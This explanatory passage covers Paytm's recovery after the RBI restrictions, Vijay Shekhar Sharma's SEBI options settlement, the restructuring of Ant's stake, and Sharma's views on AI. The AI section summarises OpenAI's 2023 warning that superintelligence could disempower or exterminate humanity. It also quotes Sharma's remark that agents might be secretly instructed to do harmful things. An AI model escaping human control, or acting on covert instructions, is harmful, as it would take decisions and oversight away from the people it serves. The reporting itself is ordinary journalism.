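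Most users therefore kept a working app, but Paytm's monthly users still fell from about 10 crore at the end of 2023 to about 7 crore in the autumn of 2024. One97's revenue fell from Rs 9,978 crore in the financial year 2024 to Rs 6,900 crore in the next, partly because it sold a ticketing business to Zomato. Its sales staff shrank by about 3,500 in the first three months of 2024. One97 also wrote off its Rs 227 crore investment in the bank, which helps explain why it could say in April 2026 that losing the licence would have no financial impact.

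### Sharma's share options

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the stock-market regulator, pursued a separate case about Sharma's share options. One97 had granted him 2.1 crore options in October 2021, just before the IPO. Each option let him buy one share for Rs 9 if he met certain conditions. At the issue price, the grant would have been worth about Rs 4,500 crore.

Indian rules do not let a listed company grant stock options to its promoter (the person who controls it) or to a director who directly or indirectly holds more than 10%. Before the IPO, Sharma moved about 3.1 crore shares into a family trust, which reduced his direct stake from 14.7% to 9.1%, and One97 told investors that it had no promoter. SEBI questioned this in 2024. The dispute was over whether a founder who ran the company, and whose family trust held the shares he had moved, counted as an ordinary employee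 under the rules.

Sharma gave up all the options in April 2025, when they were worth around Rs 1,800 crore. This led to an accounting charge of Rs 492 crore for One97, because a company must record the remaining expense of cancelled options at once. In May 2025, Sharma and One97 settled with SEBI without admitting or denying the allegations. Each paid Rs 1.11 crore, and Sharma agreed to accept no options from any listed company for three years.

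### How Ant left

Sharma's voting power in One97 had meanwhile grown without a cash payment. In 2023 his Dutch company, Resilient Asset Management, took over about 10.2% of One97 from Antfin, a unit of Ant. In return, Resilient gave Antfin optionally convertible debentures, a form of debt that can turn into shares. According to VCCircle's *Paytm founder’s Resilient Asset Management to sell stake in fintech firm* (2026), Resilient got the shares and their votes, while Antfin kept the financial interest, so Antfin gains if the shares rise and gets the money when Resilient sells any.

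The arrangement reduced a Chinese group's voting power in One97 and roughly doubled Sharma's. Antfin later sold its remaining direct holding, and Resilient is now selling the rest on its behalf. In August 2026 Resilient sold 3% of One97 for about Rs 2,949 crore and kept 7.2%, according to Free Press Journal's *Paytm Block Deal Sees Rs 2,949-Crore Stake Sale*.

On 1 December One97 announced that Resilient would sell up to 1.98% more. The sale reportedly went through the next day at Rs 1,761.60 a share, and the share price fell by as much as 5%, according to Business Standard's *Paytm slides 5% as Vijay Shekhar Sharma-linked entity likely sells stake* (2026). Sharma receives none of this money and keeps his direct stake of about 9%, so the sale does not necessarily suggest that he has lost confidence in the company. It does reduce his share of the votes, which was about 19% before these two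 sales, including Resilient's shares, and would be about 14% after the full December sale.

### One97 at the end of 2026

One97 earned Rs 225 crore after tax on revenue of Rs 2,648 crore in July to September 2026, its sixth profitable quarter in a row, according to Business Standard's *Paytm Q2FY27 net profit jumps 10-fold to ₹225 crore, revenue up 28%* (2026). The tenfold rise in profit is misleading because a one-off charge of Rs 190 crore had cut the year-earlier figure to Rs 21 crore. EconoTimes' *One 97 Communications Reports ₹2.25 Billion Profit as Revenue Rises 28%* (2026) also notes that the charge was much smaller this time. Operating profit before interest, tax and depreciation, which is a better guide, rose 90% to Rs 270 crore.

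Paytm has not fully recovered. It had 8.5 crore monthly users in that quarter, a crore more than a year earlier but still fewer than before the restrictions. Its quarterly revenue also remains below the Rs 2,850 crore of late 2023. Macquarie's point about lending has held up fairly well, since revenue from distributing loans and other financial products grew by 49%, about twice as fast as revenue from payments. Paytm got around the ban on lending by arranging loans for other lenders.

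Paytm may also get its wallet back. On 13 November 2026 the RBI gave preliminary approval to Paytm Payments Services, One97's wholly owned subsidiary, to issue wallets. The subsidiary must pass system and cyber security audits before starting, according to Free Press Journal's *Paytm Gets RBI's In-Principle Approval To Operate Wallets Through Payments Services Subsidiary*. The approval suggests that the RBI's objections to the bank do not extend to every Paytm company. The wallet will probably add little revenue now that most people pay by UPI, and One97's finance chief, Madhur Deora, had already told analysts that it was less important than three years earlier.

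On the day of the approval, the shares reached Rs 1,960 on the National Stock Exchange, which Business Standard's *Paytm Share Price Target* (2026) calls an all-time high. That was Rs 10 above the opening price at the November 2021 listing, according to Business Standard's *Paytm wallet likely to see revival following RBI's in-principle nod* (2026), but below the Rs 2,150 that IPO investors had paid before trading began.

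| Date | Share price | Compared with the issue price |
|---|---|---|
| IPO, November 2021 | Rs 2,150 | – |
| First day's close, 18 November 2021 | Rs 1,560.80 | 27% lower |
| Close on 31 January 2024 | about Rs 761 | 65% lower |
| Record low, May 2024 | Rs 310 | 86% lower |
| Low for 2026, 30 March | Rs 930.60 | 57% lower |
| Record high, 13 November 2026 | Rs 1,960 | 9% lower |
| Late morning, 2 December 2026 | Rs 1,741.50 | 19% lower |

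Paytm's share price still depends heavily on regulation. It fell by more than 9% in the two trading days before 20 November on reports of a further delay to merchant fees on UPI payments. Those fees would give Paytm a new source of income. The brokerage Nomura kept its target of Rs 2,300, which is above the IPO price. From their price on 2 December, the shares would have to rise by 23% to return to the IPO price.

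## Sharma on AI: the 2023 warning and the 2026 case for building

### The post of July 2023

In July 2023, about half a year before the RBI's harshest order against the payments bank, Sharma posted a short warning about AI on Twitter (now X). He was reacting to *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), in which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a new research team on 5 July. The team would work on controlling superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. OpenAI warned that such AI might cause human disempowerment, the loss of people's control over their future, or even human extinction.

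Companies train AI models partly on people's judgements of their answers. OpenAI argued that this would stop working once the models were much smarter than the people judging them. It planned to build an AI researcher of roughly human ability and run many copies of it to solve the problem. It gave itself four years and set aside 20% of the computing power it had secured. Connor Leahy, an AI safety advocate quoted in NDTV's *Paytm CEO Raises Concern After OpenAI's Blog On 'Human Extinction'* (2023), objected that a human-level AI could do great damage before anyone had learned to control it.

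Sharma's post was two sentences long. Zee News seems to have printed the version closest to the original, with missing articles and an arrow typed as "=>". NDTV tidied the grammar and replaced the arrow with "and".

| | OpenAI | Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | "we believe it could arrive this decade" | "In less than 7 years we have system" |
| Harm | "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction" | "may lead to disempowerment of humanity => even human extinction" |
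| Benefits | Could help solve many of the world's most important problems | Nothing |
| Power that people and countries already hold | Nothing | "genuinely concerned" |

Sharma's "less than 7 years" is evidently his reading of OpenAI's phrase "this decade", counted from July 2023 to the end of 2029, which is six and a half years. *'I am genuinely concerned'* (D'Cruze, 2023) wrongly credited the seven-year figure to OpenAI, which gave no such figure.

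Sharma also treated the arrival of superintelligence by then as certain, while OpenAI thought it was only possible. Both said it could do terrible harm. Sharma's arrow suggests that disempowerment leads to extinction, whereas OpenAI named extinction as the worse of two possible outcomes. He also left out OpenAI's optimism that a concerted effort could solve the problem.

In the second sentence, Sharma stated a worry of his own, about the power that "some set of people & select countries have accumulated - already". OpenAI had called for new institutions to govern AI but had not complained about who held power. The headline on D'Cruze's article nevertheless described Sharma as "worried about human extinction". That probably alarmed him too, since he passed the warning on, but his stated concern was about power that people and governments already held. He did not name the people or countries,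 or say whether he meant power over AI or power in general. Since he was commenting on an American AI company, he probably had the leading AI companies and their home countries in mind.

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Sharma's seven-year period ends in July 2030, so it is too early to say whether superintelligence will arrive by then.

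### AI at Paytm and the job cuts

Six weeks after the post, Sharma told shareholders in a letter that Paytm was investing in AI with the aim of building an "Artificial General Intelligence software stack", according to Business Standard's *Paytm investing in AI to make artificial general intelligence software*. The letter was part of One 97 Communications' *Annual Report for the financial year 2022-23* (2023), filed on 21 August. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, a level below superintelligence.

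Sharma went on to describe a more modest system that would help financial institutions catch risks and fraud. Zee Business' *Paytm files FY23 annual report* quotes him as saying it would also protect them from "new kinds of risks due to advancement in AI". Because the letter was about payments, he more likely meant new kinds of fraud than a loss of human control. He added that building the technology in India would strengthen the country's abilities and create something useful abroad, an argument he has often repeated since.

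That December, Paytm linked AI to job losses. Business Today (2023) reported that it had dismissed more than 1,000 people, at least 10% of its staff, and that AI-led automation had replaced most of the affected roles. According to Firstpost's *AI strikes down humans as Paytm sacks over 1,000 employees* (2023), a spokesperson disputed the number but expected to save 10–15% of staff costs that financial year because AI had "delivered more than we expected". The company admitted only a "slight reduction" to Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV (2023). Yet DT Next's *Saving Big*, an account of a Bloomberg interview with Sharma, includes the statement that "we are reducing our workforce by 10 per cent".

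AI was probably not the only cause. Business Today understood that most of the cuts fell on the lending business, which had expanded quickly, and Outlook Startup reported speculation that RBI curbs on unsecured loans were behind them. The spokesperson also said that Paytm might add 15,000 people to its payments business the following year, though the RBI's restrictions came a month later.

AI became more prominent in Paytm's products once the business began to recover. By July 2025 users could search in the app with software from Perplexity, an American AI company, according to the PulseNext blog post *Paytm Pivots to AI-First Future After Layoffs* (2025). Sharma also promised a feature that would turn a user's spending into a song. In an August shareholder letter, quoted in The Week's *We are AI-first Paytm CEO outlines vision for tech-driven future of payments* (2025), he committed Paytm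 to being "AI-first, in every product we offer".

Sharma soon wanted to sell AI as well as use it. On the earnings call for July to September 2025, he told analysts that "AI is a revenue line item", according to NiftyTrader's *Paytm Bets Big on AI as Core Revenue Driver*. Paytm was then testing AI assistants that it would sell to merchants by subscription. In 2026, after its first full year of profit, it was using AI to check for fraud and collect repayments. Outlook Business' *Paytm Turned Profitable and Now It Is Going All In on AI* reports that the company planned to rent computing capacity for its models instead of building a data centre.

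*Paytm Plans 10% Staff Boost in AI Pivot With Some Roles Cut* (Gupta and Phartiyal, 2026) reported in June that Paytm would add about 4,000 people to its staff of 40,000 over nine months while dismissing about 400. The headline of *Paytm Will Hire 4000 Employees To Push AI-Led Growth* (Ghosh, 2026) puts the dismissals at 10% of staff, but the article gives the correct figure of 1%. The hiring gives some support to Sharma's claim that a company can automate work and still grow, but it doesn't show that the people who lost their jobs in 2023 found new ones.

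### From using foreign models to building Indian ones

In the summer of 2025 Sharma did not think India needed to build its own AI models. In remarks quoted by PulseNext, he argued that India had a huge population and plenty of practical problems, and could become the "use-case capital of the world" by applying other people's models. He sounded less happy about this at another event that year. According to Outlook Business' *India Must Settle for Being the AI Use Case Capital*, he had always wanted India to have its own AI, but hiring a single top researcher now cost $100 million.

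By October he was arguing the opposite, telling the Global Fintech Fest in Mumbai that India must not give up its "sovereignty of AI" to foreigners, and that it had the ability but lacked belief and ambition. In a speech reported in Inc42's *India Can’t Afford To Miss The Opportunity Of AI At Scale*, he also said that Indian founders had better access to risk capital than in 2005 or 2015. He presented AI as his next business after telecoms and payments, according to Outlook Business' *Paytm's Vijay Shekhar Sharma Bets Big on AI*. Outlook Money's *Paytm’s Sharma Denies Demonetisation Link, Backs India’s AI Future* reports that Paytm was planning a separate brand for AI products outside finance.

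Sharma gave his fullest reasons in his keynote at the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi on 20 February 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026), he said that India "must and for sure" have a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other developers can adapt. He praised the Indian company Sarvam for building one. He compared such models to engines, which every industrial country learned to make for its own cars, buses and lorries after Benz made the first.

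He went further that afternoon in a panel discussion with Harinder Takhar, his partner in the company he had started at college. The machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *From Innovation to Impact* (2026) sometimes confuses the speakers, but Sharma's main argument is clear. He argued that a model learns from the internet and gives more weight to what appears there more often. Much of what Indians know was never put online, or not in English, so a foreign model will under-represent it. His example was the common Indian belief that a child who eats bananas or curd at night may catch a cold. An Indian laboratory could choose which Indian sources to trust and train its model accordingly, but an American one has no good way of knowing which to trust.

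That is a good reason to want models trained on more Indian material, but a weaker one for treating a chosen source as "definitive knowledge", as Sharma proposed. Somebody still has to choose the source, and a traditional belief can be wrong. He wanted "tens" of Indian models, which would at least give users a choice.

Sharma answered the common claim that nobody should try to build a model without Rs 10,000 crore by pointing out that Paytm had put Rs 25,000 crore into its QR network. He also said that better methods had made training cheaper and that many Indian models could be small and built for a single industry. In October 2026 he put the cost of a model at under $100 million and offered Rs 1 crore to Rs 2 crore of his own money to founders who would build one, according to Rediff's *Vijay Shekhar Sharma's Personal Bet On India's AI Future* (2026). Two crore is only about $200,000, so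 a founder would still need other investors. Sharma said he could not commit a listed company's money to these investments, but he offered access to Paytm's merchants and users.

### Jobs, social networks and AI champions

Sharma argues for moving fast on AI because he expects it to increase economic growth. He told the February panel that if AI lets a shopkeeper run several shops instead of one, output per person rises, and that low output per person is what holds India back. He expected the economy to grow by $2 trillion in seven to ten years. He also thought jobs would change more than they would disappear. A call centre that now answers foreigners' questions could use AI to monitor the health of elderly Europeans, with a person approving each decision.

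He drew a lesson from One97's abandoned 2010 listing. He told the summit that he had seen smartphones in America and was uneasy about selling shares in a ringtone business that they were about to replace. Reports at the time blamed unsettled markets for the delay, so he may have reshaped the story in hindsight, but smartphones did make much of that business obsolete.

He put the argument most strongly in a post on X in July 2026, reported in ANI's *Vijay Shekhar Sharma* (2026). He wrote that AI gives India a "single opportunity" to build on a large scale and join the leading technology powers, and that he felt bad when people discussed new jobs and industries mainly as risks. He argued that people overstate a technology's early effects and understand its deeper ones only later. For example, he said nobody built social networks to create or destroy jobs, but over time advertising money moved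 from the news media to big technology companies, whose policies began to replace editors' judgement. He mentioned the American dispute over data centres' use of water and urged India to protect its opportunity and go "all-in".

The comparison with social networks is a better argument for owning the technology than for optimism about jobs. It shows that a country that only uses a platform may lose income and influence to its owners, but it also shows an industry losing work in a way few people foresaw. The site that published ANI's report also ran a headline that day citing Goldman Sachs' estimate that generative AI may replace 8–12% of India's non-agricultural jobs.

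In a lecture in memory of the industrialist J.R.D. Tata that week, Sharma called for "many more AI champions" to bring the technology to ordinary people. Webindia123's *India needs more AI champions to take technology to masses* (2026) also reports that he urged companies to invest in new technology instead of "milking what is there".

### Paytm Intelligence

On 9 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Paytm would start selling AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to other businesses. Deccan Chronicle's reprint, *Paytm Bets on Workplace AI Agents in Pivot Beyond Payments* (2026), cites unnamed sources who said the service, Paytm Intelligence or Pi, would handle sales, customer service and operations work. The first customers would be banks, smaller lenders and insurers in India and the United Arab Emirates. A longer extract on Live Terminal attributes the plan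 to tough competition in payments, which had limited Paytm's room to expand.

Pi had begun as a service for detecting fraud and managing risk, according to Payment Expert (2026), and would continue to do that work. Paytm therefore already had a product to offer financial companies and could show them its own use of AI.

The shares rose 5% that day to their highest price in a year, according to Business Today's *Paytm shares jump 5% to hit 52 week high* (2026). One97 told the stock exchanges that its AI work was part of its ongoing business and that it had no undisclosed material event to report, according to Sahi's *One 97 Communications Clarifies AI Investment Speculation, Denies Undisclosed Material Events*. It did not deny that Paytm planned to sell agents. Five days later, Sharma told Dey (2026), in *India can directly and bilaterally connect with any country for payment system*, that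 Paytm had never expected the world to be a market for its AI on such a scale.

### What he has said about risk since

A search found no later remark by Sharma on human extinction or on AI escaping human control. His closest remarks were answers to the audience at the February panel. When someone suggested that people were underestimating a risk from AI, he compared it to driving a car or crossing a road, which adults learn to do safely. He said he would not give an AI full control of a bank account, because it might do "some stupid thing". He also said that agents follow their instructions, and he saw a danger in what someone might secretly instruct them to do.

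Sharma can speak with authority about the AI that Paytm uses, and these remarks about it are sensible. He has put AI into products for millions of merchants and consumers, so he has useful experience of what it costs, what people will pay for and which jobs it changes. He is not a safety researcher. His 2023 post passed on a warning from OpenAI, a company building advanced AI, that nobody yet knew how to steer a superintelligence, and he added no evidence. His later comparison with driving is not evidence against that warning, because a careful driver can avoid most accidents only in a car that people know how to steer.

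### Three interpretations

Between July and October 2025, Sharma publicly changed his mind about whether India should build its own models. He may also have changed his mind about the danger of AI, since in three years he went from posting about extinction to comparing AI with traffic. But he was already telling shareholders about artificial general intelligence six weeks after the post, and he has never withdrawn the warning or explained why it no longer worries him.

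On another interpretation, Sharma has worried about concentrated power all along and sees Indian AI as the answer. This fits the wording of the 2023 post best, and it also fits his talk of sovereignty in 2025 and his complaint in 2026 about technology companies taking over from editors. It fits less well with his answer in February, when an audience member asked him directly whether AI would keep power in a few hands. He chose to discuss only money ("inequality from other perspective I am not taking it") and predicted that AI would narrow the gap between rich and poor. Indian models would also do more to counter the power of "select countries" than that of "some set of people", because the owners of successful Indian models would become powerful too.

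The least flattering interpretation is that Sharma was serving Paytm's commercial interests. Paytm needs new income, sells AI to merchants and is preparing to sell it to banks. Sharma told the same panel that Paytm had chosen small merchants because the "three, four gorillas" of consumer AI would be hard to fight. His public campaign grew along with these plans, so they probably affected how often and how warmly he spoke. They explain less about what he said, because Paytm could have sold AI agents built on foreign models, as he was recommending in July 2025, and it had nothing obvious to gain from a post about human extinction.
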